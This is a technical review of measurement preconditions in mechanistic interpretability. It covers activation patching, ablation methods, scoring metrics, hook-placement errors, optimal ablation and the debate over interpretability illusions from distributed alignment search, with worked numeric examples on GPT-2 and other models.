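# When a circuit result counts as evidence: measurement preconditions in mechanistic interpretability

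## Circuits, interventions and measurement preconditions

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. In their standard experiment, they change one internal part of the network, run the network again and compare the outputs. A change in the output suggests that the part matters for the behaviour, and no change suggests that it does not. Either conclusion can be wrong, for example because the code altered something else or because the network could not do the task even before the change. A *measurement precondition* is a condition that must hold before the result of such an experiment, positive or null, counts as evidence about the network.

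### A small model and a small task

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running total that the model keeps for each token position and updates at every layer. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between positions, and an *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron, a feed-forward network), which works on one position at a time. For example, an attention head at the last word of a sentence can copy information about an earlier name to that position. Both kinds of component read from the stream and add their output back to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the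 logits into probabilities for the next token.

Components add their outputs to a shared total, the residual stream, so a researcher can remove or replace one component's contribution and then run the rest of the model. Later components receive a different input as a result, so the effect of the change includes their responses to it.

The standing example is GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. The task is called *indirect object identification*, or IOI. They built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model scored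 the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. Whether a model "can do" a task depends on the measure chosen, and that probably explains the gap, since the higher figure compares only the two names and ignores every other token the model might score higher.

A *circuit* is a part of the network responsible for a behaviour. Researchers represent the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the routes by which one component reads another's output as edges, and look for a subgraph that produces the behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads. In outline, duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this on and make later heads attend less to "John", and name mover heads copy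 the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the right answer less likely. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but Wang and colleagues count each head only at the token positions where it does this work, which makes the circuit 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual workflow for finding a circuit. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric. They decide how finely to divide the model, such as into whole heads or single neurons. Then they intervene repeatedly and discard whatever does not seem to matter. The outcome depends on all of these decisions, which is why Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse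 subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. This is a weaker claim than calling the subgraph the mechanism, which the procedure cannot establish by itself.

Besides heads and MLP layers, researchers can change the features of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that approximates a model's activations as a combination of a few active features. This approximation leaves some reconstruction error, and *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) shows that two SAEs with equal error can preserve different information.

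### Ablation and activation patching

A component's *activation* is its output on a particular input. To *ablate* a component is to replace its activation with a value meant to remove its contribution. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method and suggest that later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, which zero ablation would also remove. They switched to mean ablation, which uses the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts.

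The choice of reference prompts matters because averaging removes only what varies across them. In ordinary IOI prompts one name always occurs twice, so an average over them would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is half of the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template, to remove the duplication but keep the grammar. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) includes two other variants: resample ablation, which takes the replacement from another input, and optimal ablation, which learns a constant. All of these methods assume that the code removes the component it names, and Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a natural-looking implementation that does not.

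*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It needs a matched pair of prompts. For the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store ...", a suitable corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which makes "John" the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out three runs:

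1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one component's activation with the saved clean one.

If the output of the third run shifts back towards "Mary", the component carried information about who was giving the milk. Both prompts are in English and call for a name, so components that deal only with those facts behave alike in the two runs, and patching excludes them, whereas ablation does not. The result of patching is also narrower. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that it traces only the difference between the two prompts. A pair of prompts that exchanges the roles of the two names and a pair that replaces both names with new ones therefore pick out different components.

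Patching can go in either direction. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, or *denoising*, tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, or *noising*, tests whether it is *necessary* to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give a simple example in which the two tests can give different results for the same component. If a component C produces the answer only when A and B both supply the right input, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising A alone has no effect because B still works. A is part of the circuit in both cases, yet one of the two experiments shows no effect for it. The second arrangement occurs in practice, as some models contain backup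 heads that take over when another head fails.

A positive patching result does not by itself identify the mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examines the common inference from "patching these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism". The experiment shows that the set is sufficient to shift the output, but other sets may also be sufficient, and the behaviour might have survived without this one. Patching in both directions, to test necessity as well as sufficiency, partly addresses this problem but does not show that the set is unique.

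### Scoring the change

The usual metric for IOI is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one (here "Mary" minus "John"). GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the IOI prompts. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. A component that raises every name's logit equally doesn't change it. It also suits the architecture, because components' contributions to the residual stream add up, and so do their contributions to the logit difference, apart from a final rescaling. By contrast, they note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when the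 top answer does.

To compare patches across prompts and models, researchers express each as a share of the gap it could have closed:

*normalised recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 0.2 after patching one head. The patch raised the score by 1.2 of the 4.0 gap between the two prompts, a recovery of 30%. A recovery of 0% means the patch did not change the score, and 100% means it restored the clean score. Recovery is negative when the patched component moves the score further towards the wrong answer.

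A 30% recovery may reflect damage to the model rather than a partial restoration of its behaviour. If a patch damages the model so badly that both names end up with the same logit, the logit difference is 0 and the recovery is (0 + 1.0) / 4.0, or 25%. With a fully symmetric pair, whose corrupted score is the clean score with its sign reversed, the same damage would give 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise checking the two answers separately. If the probability of "Mary" rose, the patch restored something, but if the only change was a fall in the probability of "John", the patch may only have done damage.

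The denominator can fail too. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) patched models that answer questions about images, such as whether one object is left or right of another. Their corrupted input was the same question with the objects swapped. As a simple measurement precondition, they kept only pairs that the model answered correctly both ways. If the model fails on the clean input, there is no correct behaviour to restore. If it fails on the swapped input, that run already gives the clean answer, so a patch has nothing to change.

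Unlike the scores above, which concern single components, *faithfulness* measures how closely a whole circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. When Wang and colleagues ablated all heads outside their 26, the average logit difference changed by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, leaving 87% of the performance. They left the MLP layers intact, so the figure describes how the 26 heads perform with the MLPs still working.

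Stöhr and colleagues use a normalised version with the same shape as recovery. Write F(H) for the average logit difference when only the heads in a set H keep working, F(all) for the intact model and F(none) for the model with every head ablated. Then

*faithfulness(H) = (F(H) − F(none)) / (F(all) − F(none))*

One formula covers both sufficiency, where H is the circuit and the score should be near 1, and necessity, where H is everything except the circuit and the score should be near 0. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% without such a baseline, so it would match the normalised score only if the model had a logit difference of zero with all its heads ablated. Readers therefore cannot compare faithfulness figures from different papers without knowing which formula produced each one.

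### An effect, a valid null and an invalid run

Huang gave GPT-2 small 200 prompts with sums of numbers up to 20, and it got none of them right. Removing a head cannot lower accuracy that is already zero, so a head that contributes to arithmetic and one that does not would have the same entry in the results table. The log-probability of the correct answer can still rise or fall, so measuring it in the same ablation might distinguish the two heads.

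The difficulty is familiar outside interpretability. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), which reports physiological measurements, observes that a failed measurement and an absent effect "produce the same number". Telling them apart requires separate evidence about the instrument. With that evidence, an experiment can end in three ways.

An *effect* is a change in the output in a run that met its preconditions. A *valid null* is the absence of a detectable change in a run that met its preconditions and could have detected one. An *invalid run* is one that failed a precondition, and it supports neither conclusion, whatever its result. For example, an intervention that hits the wrong part of the model can produce a large, reproducible change in the output.

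Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied a rule of this kind to Qwen and Llama, two openly available language models. The experiment tested whether adding a certain direction to the model's activations could switch the inner operation in prompts like (a + b) × c from addition to subtraction, or back. Quirke fixed the conditions for a valid run in advance. The model had to answer enough of the prompts correctly without any intervention, and a sanity check with substituted prompts had to succeed. At least one injection strength had to leave the answers unchanged when the operation stayed the same, to rule out an injection that breaks the model. That same strength also had to perturb the output measurably, to rule out one too weak to have an effect. Qwen met all of these conditions, but the direction did not switch the operation, which Quirke reports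 as a *bounded negative*. The Llama test was invalid, and Quirke counts it neither for nor against the finding in Qwen.

The same distinction applies in laboratory science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which deals with automated experiments, counts a reaction that yields no product as a valid negative only if both the preparation and the detection were in order. Recording every failed trial as a low response would confuse an inactive substance with an experiment that never properly ran. Dropping failed trials without recording them would change which cases the remaining sample represents, so invalid runs should be recorded under their own label. Validity also depends on the question being asked. For example, Huang's arithmetic prompts can be used to detect a shift in log-probability but not a loss of accuracy.

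A patching effect of zero can be accurate and still provide little evidence about the component. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports patching experiments on models that give in to other agents' wrong answers. When all the other agents were right, the patching effects were near zero at every layer, since there was no lost answer to restore. This result is a useful check on the procedure, but it isn't evidence that the layers are inactive when the other agents are wrong.

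A valid null result applies only to the conditions tested. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) allows a negative result to support only the verdict "not established", because the result covers one intervention at one site, at one strength, with one way of reading the output. A test with too little data can also miss a real effect. The physiological study had working positive controls (cases with a known effect, which the method detected) and a clean null for individual participants, but a calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to reveal any plausible effect. A bounded negative should therefore state the cases it covers and the largest effect it leaves possible.

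### Two terms without a settled definition

The literature has no agreed meaning for "signal preservation". Here it means that the behaviour under study is present, can be measured, and remains once the measuring apparatus is in place. Arithmetic in GPT-2 small fails the first requirement, that the behaviour be present. The last requirement matters most when the apparatus replaces part of the model. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) tests it directly by replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions and measuring how far performance on IOI drops. A similar concern applies to transcoders, which are sparse networks that stand in for an MLP layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that findings about a transcoder apply to the model only to the extent that the transcoder matches the layer it replaces.

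The term "consensus set" is no more settled, although several papers use something like it. *CIRCUS* (2026) gives each edge a stability score across many configurations of the same analysis, and its strict consensus circuit keeps only the edges that appear in every configuration. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studies image models, calls edges present in every repeated run "core edges". Bayat Makou and colleagues require only that edges appear in most runs. Here, a consensus set contains the components, or the prompts, on which several analyses or conditions agree. The image pairs that Stöhr and colleagues kept are a consensus set of prompts, because they kept a pair only if the model was right under both conditions.

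## Whether an intervention removes what it names

An effect listed for "layer 5, head 3" is valid only if the code changed that head and nothing else. Huang audited an existing implementation of head ablation and found that it did not do this. The code ran without errors and returned an effect for every head, so its output gave no sign of the mistake.

### Zeroing a head in the wrong place

Each attention layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers at every token position. The layer joins these into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix called the *output projection*, and adds the product to the residual stream. The product also has 768 numbers, but each can depend on all 12 heads.

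Researchers usually change activations with a *hook*, a function that runs when the model reaches a certain point and can overwrite the values there. The implementation that Huang audited had its hook on the attention layer's output, where it zeroed a block of 64 numbers for each head. By then the projection has already mixed the heads. The correct hook acts on the projection's input, where each head still has its own 64 numbers. The wrong version raises no error because the projection's input and output have the same length.

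A layer with two heads is enough to show the difference. Suppose that each head outputs a single number, 2 for head 1 and 1 for head 2, and that the projection computes two channels:

- channel 1 = head 1 + 2 × head 2 = 4
- channel 2 = 3 × head 1 − head 2 = 5

Setting head 1 to zero before the projection changes the layer's output from (4, 5) to (2, −1). Zeroing channel 1 after the projection gives (0, 5), which deletes part of head 2's contribution and leaves everything head 1 added to channel 2. If later layers read only channel 2, head 1 will seem to have no effect, even though zeroing it before the projection changes that channel from 5 to −1. If head 1 had output 0 on this prompt, removing it would change nothing, but zeroing channel 1 would still delete head 2's contribution of 2 and could make head 1 seem to have an effect.

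Before any experiment, Huang's code checks that the hook zeroes the requested slice of the projection's input and no other channel, and that the model returns to its original output once the hook is removed. Such tests take little work and don't require knowing what the heads do.

The width of the slice needs some care in other architectures. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zeroes slices of the projection's input at every token position, and computes the width of a slice by dividing the actual size of that input by the number of heads. This also works for grouped-query models, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Dividing by the number of shared sets instead would produce slices that each cover several heads.

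SAE features raise a similar problem. When a researcher edits one feature and writes the edited reconstruction back into the model, the reconstruction error is deleted too, so the measured effect combines the edit with that loss. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives a correction, which is to keep the original activation and add only the difference that the edit makes to the reconstruction.

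### How much the wrong hook changed

Huang measured the damage by ablating each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both ways on a copying task. Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 prompts and, before computing any effects, split them into a discovery half for choosing heads and a held-out half for evaluating them. A head's effect was the drop in the average log-probability of the right word when the head was ablated, measured in *nats*, the unit of the natural logarithm. A loss of 1 nat divides a probability by about 2.7.

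On the discovery half, the effects measured with the two hooks had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The two estimates for a head differed by 0.067 nats on average. This is more than twice the average effect of randomly chosen heads, so for most heads the error would be larger than the effect being measured. The effect of the most important heads was about six times larger than the error, so Huang overstates the error in describing the two as comparable. Huang found the error in one codebase, and it is unknown how many published results contain it.

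The choice of score also mattered. Huang's control task was the arithmetic from the previous section, on which accuracy was already zero, so it could not fall further. On copying, GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the prompts right, but accuracy doesn't change when the model loses confidence in the right word and still ranks it first. If the word's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, the model still gets the prompt right. Huang therefore used log-probability for every later comparison. It averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic.

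With the correct hook, the five heads that mattered most on the discovery half were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11. On the held-out half, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five, which averaged 0.051. No set of either kind reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was also almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The effect is therefore real and repeatable, at least for these prompts.

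The effect may not be specific to copying. Removing the five heads raised the loss by about 0.27 nats on arithmetic and by 0.139 nats more than that on copying. Among the random sets, 7.8% showed a gap at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then reran the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the outcome, and the gap shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and nearly everything later in the model depends on them, so general disruption is a plausible explanation for much of the effect.

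The result on this last point was different in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads. The two hooks again gave unrelated results, with a correlation of 0.001 and no shared heads in the top five, and arithmetic accuracy was again zero. Copying accuracy was 90.0%, so it could fall further. Intervening on the chosen heads worsened performance by 0.586 nats, compared with 0.080 for random sets. The effect of the chosen heads was 0.492 nats larger on copying than on arithmetic, while random sets averaged a gap of 0.023 (p = 0.001). This makes the GPT-2 result more informative because it shows that the comparison can detect a large task-specific effect.

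Huang claims only that removing these heads has a repeatable effect, larger than that of removing matched heads, and does not claim that any of them carry out the copying. Both models belong to one family, and the study used one control task and one split of the data. It used zero ablation throughout, so part of the 0.412 nats may come from the inserted zeros rather than from the loss of what the heads contributed.

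### What takes the place of the removed activation

A component's output on a prompt is the sum of its average over some set of reference prompts and a prompt-dependent deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to distinguish zero ablation, which removes both parts, from mean ablation, which removes only the deviation.

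A hypothetical attention head outputs 9 when the first name in an IOI prompt is the repeated one and 11 when the second name is. Its average output is 10, and all its information about the names is in whether the output is 1 above or 1 below that average.

| Ablation | Replacement | Value in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 | What happens if the whole output disappears? |
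| Mean | Average over reference prompts | 10 | What happens if the output stops varying with the prompt? |
| Resample | Output on another random prompt | 9 or 11 | What happens if the output belongs to a different prompt? |
| Optimal | The constant that costs the model least | Found by search | How well can the model do with a constant here? |

Suppose a later neuron subtracts 10 from the head's output and uses the result, which is normally −1 or +1. Under mean ablation the neuron gets 0, which carries no information about the names. Under zero ablation it gets −10, which amounts to a signal for "first name repeated" ten times stronger than any in training. Zero ablation was supposed to remove information but inserts false information instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and there is no reason to expect it to be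 neutral.

The other methods reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Resampling uses only values that the head produces, but in this example it supplies the wrong name's value half the time. The mean of 10 is harmless to a neuron that subtracts 10. But the head never outputs 10 either, and a component that responds less regularly to its input could behave strangely at that value.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of harm *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion is the loss of what the component knew about the prompt. Spoofing is what happens when the replacement makes the rest of the model treat the prompt as a different one, or puts it into a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion says how much the component matters. Li and Janson therefore ask what the best performance is that the model could have achieved without the component,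 and choose the replacement accordingly:

*a\* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))*

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. The average is over the task's prompts.

No ablation whose replacement value carries no information about the prompt can have a smaller effect than optimal ablation. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random draw of one. The expected loss of a random draw is an average over the losses of the individual constants, so it cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Zero, mean and resample ablation delete exactly as much information about the prompt as optimal ablation does, so Li and Janson attribute any extra loss under those methods to spoofing.

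On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the optimal-ablation effect for the median head or MLP layer was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect, 17.7% of the resample effect and 33.0% of the mean effect. If Li and Janson's argument is right, the inserted value caused about nine tenths of the zero-ablation effect for a typical component. They found the constants by gradient descent, which can miss the true optimum, but a better search could only lower the optimal-ablation effect.

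They also compared each method with *counterfactual ablation*, which takes the replacement from a matched prompt with different names, much as noising does in activation patching. The matched prompt keeps the grammar and most of the words, so the replacement tends to fit with the rest of the run. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This similarity is useful because many tasks do not allow matched prompts.

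Optimal ablation can show a small effect even when the model depends heavily on a component. If the component does the same thing on every prompt in the task, a constant can replace it perfectly, so mean and optimal ablation will both show zero effect. For example, both would miss a head that signalled "the next word is a name" equally on every IOI prompt, though zero ablation might reveal it. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation to test whether reasoning models need certain heads at all, and treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

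Zero and mean ablation often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, while performance on separate arithmetic problems fell by 60.2% and 55.4%. If the effect had come mostly from setting the heads' outputs to zero, it would have shrunk far more under mean ablation, so the comparison is a useful check on the study's main experiments, which used zero ablation throughout.

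An experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, had the opposite result. It tested which attention head in layer 12 produced an SAE feature in that layer that was active when a sequence of tokens repeated. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14%, so the apparent circuit of one head and one feature disappeared. For a different feature and head in the same layer, both methods reduced the activation by about 30%.

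The mean-ablation figure does not establish that head 3 is irrelevant, because the mean came from the same test sequences, every one of which contained a repetition. If head 3 signals the presence of a repetition in roughly the same way each time, mean ablation leaves that signal in place. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem through their choice of reference prompts. Ablating with a mean over sequences without repetition would distinguish an irrelevant head from one whose signal survived the ablation.

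The code published with the result attaches its hook to the output of the whole attention module and then tries to select a head from that output. The projection has already combined the heads by that point, so the snippet is probably not the exact code that ran. Anyone relying on either number should first confirm where the intervention took place.

The choice of replacement values also affects faithfulness scores for whole circuits, as discussed in a later section. Requiring a circuit to work across a range of values reduces the dependence on any one of them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) call a circuit robust to patching if its output stays within a fixed distance of the full model's when the components outside the circuit are given any set of values they can reach over a continuous region of inputs. They prove this with neural network verification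 software instead of testing a sample of values. Their experiments use image models that are standard in verification research, and such proofs are much harder to obtain for large language models.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

A model can end up in an unnatural state even when every replacement value comes from a real run, because a value can be normal by itself and abnormal next to the others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the disc's edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. In their experiments, three common kinds of intervention, including SAE reconstruction, produced activations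 that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

Such a departure is harmless if the next layer ignores the direction in which the activation has moved, because nothing downstream changes. It does harm when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a route through the network that natural inputs do not use. Grant and colleagues stress that whether this matters depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how the model normally gets its answer, but not for an engineer who only wants to change that answer.

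Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an ordinary patch can open such a route. They study patches that replace an activation along only one direction, because a direction may correspond to a single piece of information, such as the order of two names, while a whole component mixes many.

As a simple example of the problem, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on one prompt and −1 on another, but no later part of the model uses it. The second controls the output but is 0 on every prompt. The two activations are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the output is the same for both.

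Patching from the second prompt into the first along the diagonal direction (1, 1) moves the activation (1, 0) along the diagonal until its position in that direction matches that of (−1, 0). That position depends on the sum of the coordinates, so the sum must fall from 1 to −1. Moving along the diagonal changes both coordinates equally, so the patch subtracts 1 from each, giving (0, −1). The second coordinate has changed for the first time, and the output changes with it.

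Patching either coordinate alone would have left the output unchanged, and so would copying the entire activation. The diagonal patch changes the output because it uses variation in a coordinate that doesn't affect the output to move one that is normally constant. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction *disconnected* and the second *dormant*.

A slightly larger network shows why this can mislead. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x) for an input x, and its output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it returns x. A researcher runs it on an input of 1 and patches in activations from a run on an input of 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected, since that unit carries the signal. Patching along the diagonal of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5, so the two patches are equally successful if judged by the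 output alone.

### The dormant route in GPT-2

Researchers often find directions with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired output. Because DAS optimises the output without regard to which routes the model normally uses, Makelov and colleagues expected it could settle on a dormant one. They tested this on the IOI task with pairs of prompts that differed in name order ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary").

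They ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero, and on the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant part in the task to this MLP. It has 3,072 hidden activations, which a matrix compresses to 768 numbers for the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden space have no effect on anything later. That leaves plenty of room for disconnected directions. All earlier information at that position has to pass through the residual stream.

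The score is the share of the model's normal logit difference that the patch removes. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that, the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

| What the patch replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

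The three results are close to each other in the residual stream but conflict in the MLP layer. There, replacing the activation along one direction removes almost half of the logit difference, yet replacing the entire activation, which includes that direction, slightly helps the model. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when its disconnected part is removed, even though that part cannot affect the output by itself. The two-coordinate example predicts this pattern. The two columns are not quite comparable, because every direction in the residual stream is read by at least one later component. For that column, Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if the three main name mover heads did not read it.

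In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, and DAS still found a direction in the hidden activations, with an even stronger effect. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so finding an effective direction in the original layer doesn't show that it had learned anything about them.

They found a stronger version of the pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching one direction in an MLP layer made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole layer. They connect this to earlier work in which researchers changed a fact by editing an MLP layer's weights, even in layers that did not seem to store the fact. Like a patch, an edit can create a route for the new answer, so a successful edit does not show where the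 model stored the old one.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reproduced the main measurements and agreed that such directions are common. They object to the word "illusion" because they think these directions are facts about the network's geometry that a good method should be able to find.

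Wu and colleagues' most technical argument concerns the test in the last row of the table. Everyone agrees that the direction of the third unit is the faithful one in the three-unit network. But it also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which adds nothing to the output because twice −0.4 plus 0.8 is zero. When they patch with only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the intended change. The faithful direction would therefore count as an illusion by this test.

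The 20% depends on the length of the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length makes the patch move the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The diagonal direction also passes the test after rescaling, because the network's single output depends on only one direction, and every candidate reduces to that direction once its disconnected part is removed. Without rescaling, the faithful direction keeps 20% of its effect and the misleading one keeps 40%. The test therefore cannot distinguish them here with or without rescaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion but not their claim about rescaling. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small can pass on up to 768 directions,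 so the test need not fail there, and the measurements in that model did separate the two cases.

Whether a direction counts as "disconnected" or "dormant" also depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the coordinates of the three-unit network turns the misleading direction into the faithful one. They argue, however, that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP layer with those of other components, and that attention heads and MLP layers appear to have different functions. Calling the direction an illusion therefore assumes, as most circuit research does, that the network's own components are the right units for an explanation.

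Wu and colleagues also question whether there was any effect to explain. Intervening on the direction in the MLP layer made GPT-2 switch to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that measuring an effect as a share of the logit difference can exaggerate it. If the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would fall by about 50%. But GPT-2 is far more confident than that on this task. Its logit difference is usually about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds for the right name from roughly 33 to 1 to 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one direction in one layer, even if it rarely changes the answer.

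The reply's criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do no more than produce the answer it was trained to produce. The conference version of the paper (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024), which added Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, says that the effect appears strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Overfitting does not explain the IOI result, because those test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

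The two sides largely agree on what the experiment supports, so their dispute over the word matters less than it seems. Patching the direction in the MLP layer shows what the network would do in a state that the patch created, but not that the layer carries information about name order in a normal run. The −8% for the entire activation is evidence that it does not. The layer could still contain two signals about name order that cancel exactly and that the patch separates. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, and the random-weights experiment supports them, since the same kind of direction appears in a network that could not have learned such signals.

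### How often patches take a hidden route

It is hard to measure how often this happens in practice, because nobody knows in advance which routes a real model uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) got around this by adding hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not affect the models' normal answers. Switching them off after a successful patch showed whether the success had depended on them.

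When Liu and Chen ran DAS on these altered models, it relied heavily on the planted pathways. For the types of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" came mainly through the planted pathways. Liu and Chen calibrated the pathways to have a large effect, so these figures describe models where a strong unused pathway is available. They still show that optimising for the right output does not prevent DAS from using such a pathway.

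Liu and Chen also could not identify the affected patches by how unusual the patched activation was. By two common measures of distance, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway on the same task were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. The three-unit network suggests why distance is a poor guide. Its natural states all have the form (x, 0, x), and both the faithful patch, which gives (1, 0, 5), and the misleading patch produce states outside that set.

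A test further downstream worked better. It repeats the patched run while keeping each later MLP neuron's activation within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect is lost. The test was good at distinguishing patches that succeeded by the wrong route when that route pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

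The test flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches in unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successful patches on a subject–verb agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. They treat these as unconfirmed candidates.

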